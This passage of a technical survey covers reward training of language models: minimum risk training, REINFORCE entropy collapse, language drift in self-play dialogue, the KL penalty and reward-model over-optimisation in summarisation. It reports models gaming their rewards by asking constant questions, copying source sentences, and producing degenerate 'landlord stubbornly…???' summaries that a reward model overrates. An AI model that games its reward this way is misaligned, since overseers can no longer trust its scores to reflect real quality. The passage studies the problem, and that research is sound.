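On five Chinese-to-English test sets, minimum risk training raised BLEU by between 5.2 and 7.2 points over next-word training. Two evaluators compared 100 pairs of translations without knowing which system had produced them. They preferred the reward-trained system in 54% and 53% of pairs and the other in 22% and 25%. This is a better result than Google's, from a much smaller test. The BLEU gain was also several times larger, which fits Google's suggestion that people cannot notice a gain of less than one point. Shen and colleagues got smaller gains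 for English to French (29.88 to 31.30) and English to German (16.45 to 18.02). They suspect that one reason is the number of human references, since the Chinese data had four per sentence and the others only one. (*BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, from 2023, describes the later use of minimum risk training with learned quality metrics.)

Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) showed in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* that, because of this rescaling, minimum risk training doesn't maximise the average reward. In their theoretical counterexample, a single parameter sets the probabilities of three outputs. The average reward is highest when the parameter is 0.25, but the method settles at about 0.295, where the average reward is only 0.002 below its maximum.

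### Probability moves to the likeliest words

Choshen and colleagues mainly studied REINFORCE, particularly what produces its gains in translation. They trained a German-to-English system on next-word prediction and then on BLEU. They estimated a separate reward for each generated token by sampling 20 completions of the sentence and averaging their BLEU scores.

BLEU on the test set rose from 30.31 to 30.73, while the average entropy of the next-token distribution fell from 3.45 to 2.82. These averages were estimated from 1,000 contexts before training and another 1,000 after it, where a context is a source sentence together with the part of the translation written so far. If the entropies are in nats, the effective number of next tokens fell from about 31 to 17. Choshen and colleagues call this concentration of probability on the most likely tokens the peakiness effect.

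After reward training, the system ranked the correct token (the one in the human reference) first more often and second less often, with little consistent change further down the top ten. This limits what the method can repair, because in about half of the contexts where the original system did not rank the correct token first, it ranked it fourth or lower.

A simulation followed the process for longer. The model had one adjustable number for each of 30,715 tokens and took its starting probabilities from a real translation system. The target token had a reward of 2, the ten initially most probable tokens had a reward of 1, and the rest had 0. Over 100,000 REINFORCE steps, entropy fell from about 3 to about 0.001, so the model became practically certain of one token.

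That token was often the wrong one. The target became the most probable token within 100,000 steps only if it had started in second place. If it started below fourth place, its probability hardly rose even after a million steps. These conditions favoured learning, since the rewards had no noise and the step size was 0.1, compared with around 0.0001 in real translation systems.

In this simulation, the policy could thus concentrate its probability on other outputs long before it found the highest-scoring one. As the distribution narrowed, the model sampled everything else less often, including the target, so collapse and poor exploration reinforced each other.

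### A reward that carries no information

The reward in the simulation favoured the ten tokens that were already most probable, so the reward, rather than sampling, could have caused the fall in entropy. Choshen and colleagues therefore ran a control in which every token had the same reward of 1. They applied one REINFORCE step to each of 10,000 starting distributions from the translation system. Average entropy still fell, from 2.9 to 2.85, and most of the updates raised the probability of the top token.

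This seems impossible at first, because the expected update under a constant reward is zero. The toy model from earlier, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for A, B and C, shows how both can be true. When REINFORCE samples an output with a reward of 1 and a step size of 1, it raises that output's adjustable number by one minus its probability and lowers each of the others by their own probabilities. A's number goes up by 0.5 half the time and down by 0.5 half the time, so its average change is zero. The same holds for B and C. But the probabilities after a single step look like this:

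| Output sampled | Chance | New probability of A | New probability of B | New probability of C | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.97 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 1.06 |

Entropy starts at 1.03 and averages 0.92 after the step. It rises only if the model samples C, and then only slightly. The average change in the adjustable numbers is zero, but entropy can still fall on average because it is not proportional to them.

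The effect builds up over many steps for another reason, which is that the policy drifts quickly while its probability is spread out and slowly once it is concentrated, so it spends most of its time concentrated. If A has a probability of 0.99, sampling it raises its number by only 0.01, and the distribution barely changes. A larger correction comes only when the model samples something else, which happens about once in 100 steps.

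Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, studied the same tendency in small decision problems and called it "committal" behaviour. In a problem with three actions worth 1, 0.7 and 0, they compared two baselines, which are amounts subtracted from each reward. The two baselines produced equally noisy updates. With the lower baseline, most samples counted as successes, so the policy quickly settled on an action it had already tried, and in some runs this was the action worth 0.7. With the higher baseline, all 15 runs reached the best action. These runs used a variant of REINFORCE, but plain REINFORCE behaved similarly. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) later formalised the idea as a "committal rate".

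Subtracting the average reward eliminates the effect when the reward is constant, because every update is then zero. Minimum risk training includes this subtraction, which helps explain why Choshen and colleagues saw only a little extra concentration when they repeated the simulation with it. But the method was no better at finding the target, and again succeeded only if the target had started second.

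When they ran the full translation experiment with a constant reward, BLEU still rose to 30.72, almost exactly the 30.73 achieved by training on BLEU. They concluded that the gains from REINFORCE may come partly from concentration and have little to do with the reward. This was plausible because earlier work had found that lowering a language model's sampling temperature could bring similar gains. But they report only BLEU and token ranks for the constant-reward run, not entropy, so the link to concentration is an inference.

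Choshen and colleagues showed that probability became more concentrated, but they did not show that the translations became less fluent. They reported no human ratings, output perplexity or counts of repeated phrases, and they regard concentrated distributions as an advantage for producing fluent sentences. The entropy figures imply that diversity per input fell, but the study did not measure this directly by sampling several translations of the same sentence.

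### Temperature, scaling and a change of subject matter

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, varied concentration to test whether it explains the gains. They also translated from German to English, and computed BLEU rewards on IWSLT14, a collection of about 159,000 sentence pairs from transcribed talks. They started with two models, one already trained on those talks and one trained only on WMT15, which has 3.9 million sentence pairs from other sources.

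They changed the sampling temperature in some runs. In others they made some rewards negative, either by rescaling them to run from −0.5 to 0.5 or by subtracting a running average. They also tried a constant reward and minimum risk training with five samples per sentence. They ran each setting three times and translated the test set using a search that kept the five best partial translations at each step.

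| Training | Top-token probability, familiar talks | BLEU, familiar talks | Top-token probability, new talks | BLEU, new talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | – | 34.12 | – | 20.35 |
| REINFORCE | +24.8% | 34.24 | +88.6% | 22.62 |
| With temperature 1.2 | +16.9% | 34.15 | +78.9% | 21.58 |
| With temperature 0.8 | +29.7% | 34.26 | +95.1% | 23.82 |
| With rescaled rewards | +24.4% | 34.30 | +87.8% | 23.50 |
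| With average reward subtracted | +27.8% | 34.40 | +94.7% | 24.53 |
| With constant reward | +1.0% | 34.13 | +115.3% | 20.35 |
| Minimum risk training | +32.9% | 34.68 | +103.7% | 27.08 |

Kiegeland and Kreutzer conclude that BLEU gains are not tied to concentration, because rescaling the rewards gave a higher BLEU score than plain REINFORCE with slightly less concentration. That comparison is rather weak evidence, since among the runs with an informative reward, those that concentrated more also tended to gain more. Minimum risk training was highest on both measures, and the run with a temperature of 1.2 was lowest on both.

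The constant reward on the new talks is much better evidence. It concentrated probability more than any other setting but did not improve BLEU. The absolute figures in the paper's appendix imply that the average probability of the top token rose from about 0.45 to 0.97, whereas under ordinary REINFORCE it rose to 0.85. Yet the average probability of the correct token fell by 0.123, while ordinary REINFORCE raised it by 0.095. Kiegeland and Kreutzer say that scores got worse during training, so the BLEU score of exactly 20.35 in all three runs probably means that no later version beat the starting model on the development data. A smaller step size limited the damage but gained only 0.09 BLEU points.

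Further training on the human translations of the talks reached a BLEU score of 29.38, higher than training with any reward, while raising the top token's probability by only 25.3%. Together with the evidence above, this shows that strong concentration of the distribution is neither necessary for a large improvement nor enough to produce any. The two are correlated among the informative rewards, probably because raising the probability of correct tokens also concentrates the distribution.

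Kiegeland and Kreutzer's results on the familiar talks can't show whether Choshen and colleagues' result was a fluke. The constant reward barely concentrated the distribution in that run, so the run did not test whether concentration helps. The two studies also used different models and step sizes. Kiegeland and Kreutzer suggest that constant rewards looked so successful in the earlier study because the system had little left to learn from data it had already been trained on. No method in their own table gained more than 0.6 BLEU points on the familiar talks, and a gain of 0.4 could easily come from something other than the reward.

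### What is left of the original claim

Both studies found that REINFORCE concentrates probability, and Kiegeland and Kreutzer saw this at every temperature and reward scale they tried. Concentration explains, at most, small BLEU gains on familiar data. The claim that REINFORCE can only promote tokens already near the top is too strong, since Kiegeland and Kreutzer found that a higher temperature moved more correct tokens out of the lowest ranks.

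Choshen's group later identified one cause of that limit. In *Reinforcement Learning with Large Action Spaces for Neural Machine Translation*, Yehudai, Choshen and colleagues (2022) compared output vocabularies of 17,000 to 31,000 tokens with one of 1,000, using minimum risk training on BLEU mixed with next-word prediction. Across four source languages, the reward added an average of 0.3 BLEU points with the large vocabularies and 1.2 with the small one. The shift of correct tokens into first place was also more than twice as large with the small vocabulary. A model with fewer tokens to choose from needs fewer samples to try each of them. For German, however, the small-vocabulary model still scored lower after reward training, at 23.23 BLEU against 25.67 for the large-vocabulary model.

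Donato, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *MAD for Robust Reinforcement Learning in Machine Translation*, treated concentration as an obstacle to further learning. Across nine translation tasks, with the model always choosing the most probable next token, next-word training averaged 25.9 BLEU, REINFORCE 25.8, minimum risk training 26.8 and their own method 27.8. Their method samples translations of each sentence at 12 different temperatures, scores them relative to one another, and gives less weight to any whose probability is far from the middle of the group. The model therefore learns less from translations it is already very sure of, which slows the collapse and lets training improve the model for longer. The reasoning models of 2025 also had to find good answers among their own samples, so loss of entropy became a problem for them too.

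## 2016–2020: dialogue systems trained on conversational rewards

BLEU and ROUGE compare a model's text with something a person wrote. This works badly for conversation, because most messages have many good replies that share hardly any words. Researchers who wanted to train dialogue systems on a reward therefore chose indirect measures of a good conversation, such as the user's mood, the length of the chat or success at a shared task. Unlike BLEU and ROUGE, such a reward may contain no information about what normal English looks like.

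Training also takes thousands of conversations, which are slow and expensive to hold with people, so researchers often used a second model as the partner. If training changes both models, they can adapt to each other, and their messages then need to make sense only to each other. Researchers call the result language drift. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) lists three forms of it. Grammar can deteriorate, so that "is it a cat?" becomes "is cat?". Words can change their meaning. A model's actions can also stop matching its words, as when it agrees to one trade and then makes another.

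### Hand-written rewards

Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, wrote a reward by hand. They started with a model trained on about 80 million pairs of messages and replies from subtitles, which they had already adjusted to favour replies specific to the message. Two copies of it then talked to each other for up to five turns, and training raised the probability of replies that led to a high total reward:

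$$r=0.25\,r_{\text{easy}}+0.25\,r_{\text{new}}+0.5\,r_{\text{coherent}}$$

The first part of the reward is high if the reply is unlikely to provoke one of eight dull answers, such as "I have no idea". The second is high if a speaker's successive turns differ in meaning. The third adds the reply's average log-probability per word under the original next-word model to a measure of how well the reply predicts the message before it. Li and colleagues included the third part because ungrammatical or irrelevant replies could otherwise score well. It made up half of the reward and favoured text with a high probability under the original model.

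| Model | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 | Turns before the chat stalled | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | 0.0062 | 0.015 | 2.68 | 1.17 |
| Adjusted to favour specific replies | 0.011 | 0.031 | 3.40 | 1.44 |
| Trained on the hand-written reward | 0.017 | 0.041 | 4.48 | 1.28 |

Diversity rose here but fell in the captioning experiments. These results are compatible because Li and colleagues generated one reply per message and pooled the replies, which measures across-input diversity. A reward that penalises "I don't know" should raise that figure even if the model always gives the same reply to a given message. They did not measure diversity among several replies to the same message. The number of turns is also weaker evidence than it looks, since they counted a chat as stalled when a model gave a dull reply or repeated itself, and the reward penalised much the same behaviour.

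When human judges compared single replies, they preferred the reward-trained model in 40% of cases and the model adjusted to favour specific replies in 36%. For whole simulated conversations, the split was 72% to 12%. The reward therefore seems to have improved conversations without making individual replies noticeably worse, though the judges did not rate fluency separately.

Some conversations still repeated in a loop. In one, two speakers who were both called Daniel and both twelve kept asking each other's name and age. The repetition penalty missed this because it compared only successive turns by the same speaker, and those turns differed. Li and colleagues concluded that no hand-written reward could cover everything that matters in a conversation.

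### Self-play in negotiation

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained a model to negotiate. Two speakers divide a few books, hats and balls. Each item has a different value to each speaker, neither can see the other's values, and both score zero if they fail to agree. The researchers collected 5,808 such negotiations between people and trained the model to imitate them. They then trained it further with REINFORCE, using its points from the final deal as the reward, regardless of wording.

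When the researchers updated both negotiators, the models' language diverged from human language. To limit this, they kept the partner fixed as the original imitation model, so a private code would presumably not have helped. They also made one update on human dialogues after every four reward updates, which resembles the mixed loss used for summaries.

With both restraints, perplexity on held-out human messages rose only from 5.47 to 5.86. Lewis and colleagues note that even this rise may reflect a different negotiating strategy rather than worse English. They report that the language diverged without the restraints, but give no figures for how far.

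The fixed partner also had weaknesses. Against the imitation model, reward training raised the average score from 5.4 to 7.1 out of 10. Against people, the score fell from 4.7 to 4.3 because the share of negotiations that ended in a deal dropped from 76.5% to 67.3%. Lewis and colleagues found that models trained or programmed to pursue points tended to keep rephrasing the same demand, which worked better on the imitation model than on people. Their strongest system, which also simulated the rest of the conversation before each message, could write good English without using words in their usual sense. It sometimes opened with "I agree" and then made a counter-offer. People in the human dialogues rarely kept haggling after a message that began that way, so the simulated partner probably gave in more often.

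### Measuring drift in a translation game

Drift is hard to measure in a negotiation because there is no correct wording to compare the messages with. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, therefore devised a translation game that makes it easy to measure. One model translates a French image caption into English, and a second translates that English into German. The first model's reward is the log-probability that the second assigns to the correct German caption, so it does not depend on whether the English is good. To measure drift, the researchers calculated the BLEU score of the English against a human English caption for the same image.

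Both models had learned translation from transcribed talks before the game began. During the game, REINFORCE updated the first model and ordinary next-word training updated the second. German BLEU rose from 16.30 to 24.51, while English BLEU fell from 27.18 to 12.38. Much of the German gain did not require the English to drift. When Lee and colleagues froze the first model, leaving its English unchanged, and trained only the second, German BLEU still rose to 22.37, about three-quarters of the full gain.

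One message ended with "table" six times in a row, although the second model translated the sentence into good German. In another run, the models used "punk" to mean "child". "Punk" appeared in 15 of the 35 development examples whose human caption contained "child", although no training data linked the two words.

Diversity rose slightly when measured across all messages, but individual messages became far more repetitive. On the development captions, the number of different English tokens in use rose from 2,867 to 3,197, which is more than in the human captions. Within a message, the ratio of different tokens to all tokens fell from 0.87 to 0.65. Lee and colleagues describe this ratio as if it covered the whole set, but the figures only make sense as an average per sentence.

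The first reward added to encourage normal English was the log-probability of the message under a separate language model. It brought English BLEU back to 23.60 with the largest training set, but the model trained with this reward overused common tokens, particularly quotation marks, and its vocabulary shrank to 2,438. Adding a second reward, for messages that helped an image-matching model identify the right photograph, raised English BLEU to 24.75. The language-model reward alone gave slightly more predictable English than the two rewards together, but less accurate translations, and output perplexity does not measure that loss of accuracy.

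Lu and colleagues repeated the game but replaced REINFORCE with a method that passes an approximate gradient from the second model back through the sampled words to the first. The language drifted again, so the problem is not limited to REINFORCE. The table gives the negative log-likelihood per token of the English messages under a separate caption model, where lower values mean more predictable text.

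| Training | German BLEU (task) | English BLEU | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues: before the game | 16.30 | 27.18 | – |
| First model frozen | 22.37 | 27.18 | – |
| Task reward only | 24.51 | 12.38 | – |
| With language-model reward | 27.67 | 23.60 | – |
| With language-model and image rewards | 28.08 | 24.75 | – |
| Lu and colleagues: before the game | 15.68 | 29.39 | 2.49 |
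| First model frozen | 22.02 | 29.39 | 2.49 |
| Task reward only | 27.11 | 14.50 | 5.33 |
| Mixed with human translations, weight 0.1 | 27.43 | 19.16 | 4.05 |
| Mixed with human translations, weight 1 | 27.35 | 29.73 | 2.59 |
| Mixed with human translations, weight 5 | 24.64 | 30.84 | 2.51 |
| Seeded iterated learning | 28.29 | 29.40 | 2.15 |

Training on the task reward raised output perplexity from about 12 to about 206, if the likelihoods use natural logarithms. English BLEU fell by 10.2 points according to the paper's main text and 14.9 according to its appendix. Part of this fall came from padding, such as long rows of full stops. When Lu and colleagues limited message length, the messages overlapped more with the human captions (English BLEU recovered to 23.41) but were still very strange English (the negative log-likelihood was 5.04).

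Twenty-two participants judged which of two English captions was better without seeing the French. They preferred the caption from the model before the game to the one from the drifted model in 84% of comparisons.

The last method in the table, seeded iterated learning, alternates between the task and imitation. A copy of the model, called the teacher, trains on the task and then translates a set of sentences. The original model, the student, imitates those translations for a small number of steps, and the next teacher starts as a copy of this student. Because the imitation phase is short, the student picks up the regular parts of the teacher's language more readily than its oddities. The reward pushed the language to drift throughout training. When Lu and colleagues stopped the alternation after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and trained on the task alone, the English deteriorated at once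 while the task score continued to rise.

Seeded iterated learning beat a well-chosen mixed loss by only about one point of German BLEU. In *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) later reported weaknesses in both methods. Models trained with the mixed loss could collapse late in training, while seeded iterated learning made a model's output more predictable and worsened its perplexity on held-out human text. The researchers combined the two methods to address these problems. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication*, a 2023 review, places this work in a wider effort to find training constraints that keep artificial agents' language close to human language.

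### A penalty first used on melodies and molecules

The KL penalty came from outside dialogue research. Jaques, Gu and colleagues developed it in *Sequence Tutor* (2016) for networks that generate melodies and molecules, the latter written as strings of characters. Their original melody network predicted the next note from existing music, but its melodies wandered. The rules of music theory could serve as a reward, though they don't capture everything that makes a tune pleasant. Earlier work had used next-word training mainly to give reward training a good start, and reward training then overwrote what the model had learned. Jaques and colleagues instead kept a frozen copy of the original network as the reference model and penalised the new one for moving away from it. They report that listeners found the resulting melodies significantly more pleasing than the original network's, and that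 a larger share of the molecules was valid.

The idea came from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent is penalised for departing from a default behaviour. Jaques and colleagues credit it to Emanuel Todorov (2007), Hilbert Kappen and colleagues (2012) and Konrad Rawlik and colleagues (2012). The two earlier algorithms that Jaques and colleagues built on used either the agent's own previous policy or a uniform choice among actions as the default, but they used a model trained on data. Lu and colleagues also mention a 2017 study of communication games by Serhii Havrylov and Ivan Titov that minimised KL divergence to limit drift.

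The penalty has two parts:

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_\theta}[\ln\pi_0(x)]+H(\pi_\theta)$$

The first part rewards text to which the reference model assigns high probability, much like the language-model reward in the translation game. The second part rewards entropy. In the toy model with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and no other reward, the first part is −0.69 for a policy that always outputs A and −1.03 for the reference model itself, so on its own it favours collapse onto the most likely output. Adding the entropy leaves the collapsed policy at −0.69 and raises the reference model to 0, the highest value possible. *Sequence Tutor* compared versions with and without the entropy term because the version without it has a single best next note at every step.

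Lu and colleagues got the opposite result in the translation game. A KL penalty made both the task score and the English worse than no penalty did. Removing the entropy term helped, and they blamed that term for worsening the drift by encouraging exploration. However, their reference was a general model of English captions, not the translation model from before the game. It had no access to the French sentence, so its probabilities could not distinguish a correct translation from any other plausible caption. This result is therefore weak evidence about a penalty that uses the policy's own starting point as the reference, which is the form that developers later adopted for chat assistants.

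### Learning from a fixed batch of chats

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) extended the penalty to open-ended conversation in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. People chatted on a website with more than 40 dialogue models, which produced 14,232 pairs of user messages and model replies. The new models learned from this fixed batch rather than from live conversations, because human conversations are expensive and an untested model might say something inappropriate.

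The reward came mostly from the users' reactions. It combined positive sentiment, a change from negative to positive sentiment, the length of the conversation, the number of words the user typed, laughter (occurrences of "ha") and similarity in meaning between the user's message and the reply. A seventh component gave the model half a point each for a question word and a question mark. The researchers acknowledged that a model could easily exploit this component because it did not depend on the user.

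They used Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward Q(s, a) of adding word a to the conversation s. For a reward r and a discount γ on later rewards, it moves each estimate towards

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

where s′ is the conversation with the new word added. The model chose from a vocabulary of 20,000 words at every step, and most of these choices never occurred in the batch.

When estimates are uncertain, the largest of them tends to be too high. If two words are both worth 0, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low, the larger estimate averages 0.5. With ten such words, the largest averages 0.998. A model that can hold new conversations will try the overvalued word, get a poor result and correct the estimate, but a model trained on a fixed batch of conversations can't test the word this way.

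The study compared six training methods, all starting from the same kind of pre-trained dialogue model. Three had no KL penalty. The first was plain Q-learning. The second, a more cautious method, made several value estimates with parts of the network randomly switched off and used the lowest. The third, batch-constrained Q-learning, sampled candidate words from the pre-trained model and picked the one with the highest estimated value. The other three methods had a KL penalty. Two of these also replaced the hard maximum with a smoother function, and one of those two used an average of several pre-trained models as its reference.

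Ninety crowdworkers chatted with the models for at least three turns each and gave 718 ratings in all, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Model | Quality | Fluency | Diversity | Relatedness | Empathy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 1.64 | 1.87 | 3.13 | 1.84 | 2.09 | 10.58 |
| Plain Q-learning | 1.87 | 2.36 | 2.20 | 1.91 | 2.58 | 11.91 |
| Cautious Q-learning | 1.85 | 2.46 | 2.46 | 1.98 | 2.34 | 11.07 |
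| KL penalty | 2.38 | 3.24 | 3.42 | 2.38 | 2.56 | 13.98 |
| KL penalty, smooth maximum | 2.33 | 3.73 | 2.82 | 2.31 | 3.47 | 14.67 |
| KL penalty, smooth maximum, averaged reference | 2.60 | 3.47 | 3.00 | 2.49 | 2.89 | 14.44 |

The totals are as printed, but the five ratings for plain Q-learning add up to 10.92, so its printed total of 11.91 is probably a mistake. As a group, the penalised models had significantly higher totals than the other three (F = 4.781, p < 0.05). The test does not cover fluency or diversity separately, though fluency shows one of the widest gaps. The diversity ratings are harder to interpret, because batch-constrained Q-learning did well on diversity but worst on fluency, and Jaques and colleagues attributed its variety to randomness.

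The samples show what the raters were reacting to. When the model was trained with plain Q-learning, its replies included a question in every turn and used the maximum of 30 tokens in every sentence. One reply began "where did you get??, that sounds so exciting", and the same opening appeared again two turns later. The penalty kept the English recognisable and made the sentences more plausible, but the reward still pushed the style towards cheerful politeness. One reply to a user who had only said hello included "so happy that you're not alone".

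All the ratings in the table are below the middle of the scale. According to a footnote, reward training improved users' reactions compared with the pre-trained model but did not improve the quality ratings. The penalty prevented much of the damage that reward training otherwise did, but it did not make the conversations better than the pre-trained model's.

Jaques and colleagues also trained penalised models on one reward at a time. Of these, the model trained only on the question reward had the highest fluency rating, 4.31, even though that reward was the easiest to exploit. There was no unpenalised model trained on that reward alone for comparison. The model trained on users' sentiment had the best total, 15.40.

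### Two possible causes of the poor replies

The constant questions and maximum-length sentences look like exploitation of the reward. However, a model that overestimated the value of word combinations absent from the batch would also be expected to produce phrases such as "where did you say to me?" The KL penalty counteracts both problems, because staying close to the pre-trained model rules out strange ways of earning reward and keeps the policy near the kind of text in the batch. The improvement in ratings therefore doesn't show which problem the penalty solved.

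Two of the other versions offer indirect evidence about the role of overestimation. The cautious version took the lowest of several value estimates to reduce overestimation, but its ratings were almost the same as those of plain Q-learning. Either overestimation was not the main cause, or this method did not correct enough of it. The result for batch-constrained Q-learning suggests that overestimation did contribute. This version chose only among words sampled from the pre-trained model and still produced the least fluent text, which Jaques and colleagues attribute to value estimates that had become unrealistic as the network moved away from its starting point.

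The translation game shows that a reward can ruin a model's English without stale data, since its models trained on fresh samples throughout. But the partner was also learning, which gave the language another way to drift. Separating the causes in open-ended chat would require training an unpenalised model on the same rewards in new conversations with people.

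## 2019–2026: learned reward models in summarisation and translation

Word-overlap scores need a human reference text, and hand-written dialogue rewards capture only a few signs of a good conversation. In 2019 researchers began to train large language models on a learned reward. They asked people which of several texts was best, trained a second model to predict these choices, and used its predictions as the reward. Translation researchers similarly used learned metrics, networks that predict how highly people would rate a translation. These rewards usually agree with human judgement better than ROUGE or BLEU do, but optimising heavily for them has still made text worse, sometimes without making it less fluent.

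### From human choices to a reward

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, showed people two summaries of the same post x and trained a reward model r to minimise

$$L(r)=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\ln\sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}})-r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big)\Big],\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function σ turns the gap between two summaries' rewards into a predicted probability that a person picks the first summary. A gap of 0 gives 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. With a gap of 1, the loss is 0.31 if the person picked the first summary and 1.31 if they picked the second. The loss depends only on the gap, so the zero point is arbitrary, and Stiennon and colleagues set it at the average reward of the human-written summaries. The reward model starts as a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number.

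The policy is then trained to maximise this number minus the KL penalty. The usual algorithm was PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a refinement of REINFORCE that limits how much each update can change the policy.

A reward model is trained on a limited number of comparisons, so its score for a text is the text's real quality plus some error. Training a policy against that score makes high-scoring texts more likely, whether the score reflects quality or error. At first, many real improvements are available. Once the policy has made most of them, more of any further gain in score comes from texts that the reward model overrates, which may be unlike anything the labellers compared.

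The penalty restrains this, but it applies to unlikely wording, not to poor content. With a weight β of 0.1, making a summary 20 times as probable as before adds a penalty of 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.3. If the reward model overrates a fluent but misleading summary by more than that, training can still reinforce it.

### Summaries copied from the source

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. In two of their four tasks, the model continued a passage from a book in either a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style, and labellers picked the best of four continuations. After the model was trained on about 5,000 of these choices, labellers preferred its continuations to the original model's in 88% of cases for cheerfulness and 86% for description.

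The other two tasks were summarising Reddit posts and summarising articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. For these, the researchers used 60,000 labels and kept collecting them as the policy changed. Labellers preferred the resulting summaries to the human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles.

The model behind these apparently excellent results was mostly copying. It took whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news. A rule that copied the first three sentences beat it in 55% of the Reddit comparisons and 60% of the news ones. When Ziegler and colleagues started with a model already trained on human-written summaries, copying fell to 6% on Reddit and 30% on news.

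Most measures of degeneration would fail to detect this problem. The copied sentences were fluent because people had written them, and the summaries contained very little repetition. The summaries were also unusually accurate. The researchers checked 30 from each dataset and found that 26 and 29 made only claims the source supported, compared with 8 and 19 for the model trained on human summaries without a reward. But the summaries had lost the rewording and condensing that people expect of a summary.

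Ziegler and colleagues told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and suspected that some labellers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. According to the paper's appendix, two researchers chose the same summary out of four 61% of the time on Reddit posts, while a researcher and a labeller did so only 38% of the time. The fault therefore lay at least partly in the labellers' choices, and a reward model that predicted those choices perfectly would still have rewarded copying.

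### What the KL penalty preserved

Ziegler and colleagues also trained a model without the KL penalty to write cheerful continuations, using a classifier of Amazon reviews as the reward. For one passage from a novel, two sampled continuations both began "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" Another version was trained with an entropy bonus but no term involving the reference model. Its two continuations differed but were also gibberish. These are only examples, but they fit the split of the KL penalty into two parts described earlier. The entropy part can preserve some variety, but the part that depends on the reference model's probabilities is needed to keep the text in English.

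A coding error produced the opposite combination, fluent text with the wrong content. A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward in the cheerfulness task. Normally that would have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so training kept the output close to natural language while optimising for the lowest human ratings. The instructions told labellers to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers, who described the output as "not gibberish but maximally bad", were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

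### How human preference rose and then fell

Stiennon and colleagues tried to fix the labelling problem. They collected 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries in large batches, trained the labellers closely and checked their agreement with the researchers, which reached 77%. Their policies had 1.3 or 6.7 billion parameters and started from models trained on human-written summaries.

People preferred the smaller policy's summaries to the human ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained without a reward. The summaries had become longer, which accounted for about a third of the larger policy's advantage over its starting model. When length was adjusted for, people still preferred the larger policy's summaries to the human ones about 65% of the time. The larger policy also copied slightly less than its starting model, with 46.0% of its word pairs matching the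 post in order, down from 48.9%. Labellers rated its summaries higher for coherence, accuracy and coverage. So a learned reward can improve summaries considerably without harming their fluency.

To study over-optimisation, the researchers trained a series of policies against an earlier version of the reward model, using progressively weaker KL penalties. Labellers compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. As the policies moved further from the reference model, labellers' preference for their summaries rose and then fell, although the reward model predicted further gains. Eventually, policies with higher predicted preference had lower actual preference.

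The paper prints eight summaries from a policy with a KL divergence of about 250. If the divergence is in nats, the policy made a typical token in a 50-token summary about 150 times as probable as the reference model did. All eight follow one template. Each describes somebody's behaviour as stubborn or unreasonable, uses three question marks, misspells "thought" as "thoght", contains the word "dumbass" and asks for help with "pls". The summary of a post about a broken fridge includes "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" The summary of a post about learning gymnastics is much the same, with gymnastics in place of the fridge.

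Stiennon and colleagues note that such summaries still convey the rough gist of each post. But the summaries are not fluent, and their shared template suggests a loss of diversity across inputs, which the study did not measure.

Tests of the final reward models suggest where part of the template came from. The researchers added "What should I do?" to human summaries of posts from a Reddit forum for embarrassing stories, where nobody is asking for advice. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the version with the question higher about 66% of the time. The over-optimised policy, whose summaries end in pleas for help, had trained against an earlier reward model of that size. The 6.7-billion-parameter model favoured the added question less often but did worse on another test. It scored a post's title above the same title written twice only 58.4% of the time, compared with 84.6% for the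 smaller model.

The researchers also compared the reward models with ROUGE, using a method that needs no training. They sampled N summaries and kept the one with the highest score, with N as large as 2,048. Human preference peaked earlier under ROUGE, and at a much lower level than under any of the reward models. The KL divergence of this method is

$$\ln N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

which is only 6.6 for N = 2,048. At the same average reward, PPO policies were about as good in human eyes but further from the reference model. A given KL divergence therefore does not correspond to a fixed amount of damage.

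Models trained on ROUGE had produced summaries that broke off into fragments containing matching words. The over-optimised summaries were instead complete, excited complaints, because their reward came from a model of how Reddit users' summaries should sound. ROUGE matched labellers' preferences in about 57% of comparisons between summaries from models trained without a reward, but in only about 50%, chance level, for summaries from the larger preference-trained policy. The log-probability of a summary under the starting model did no better for that policy, so output perplexity could not have identified the better summaries either.

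### One hotel review for many different sentences

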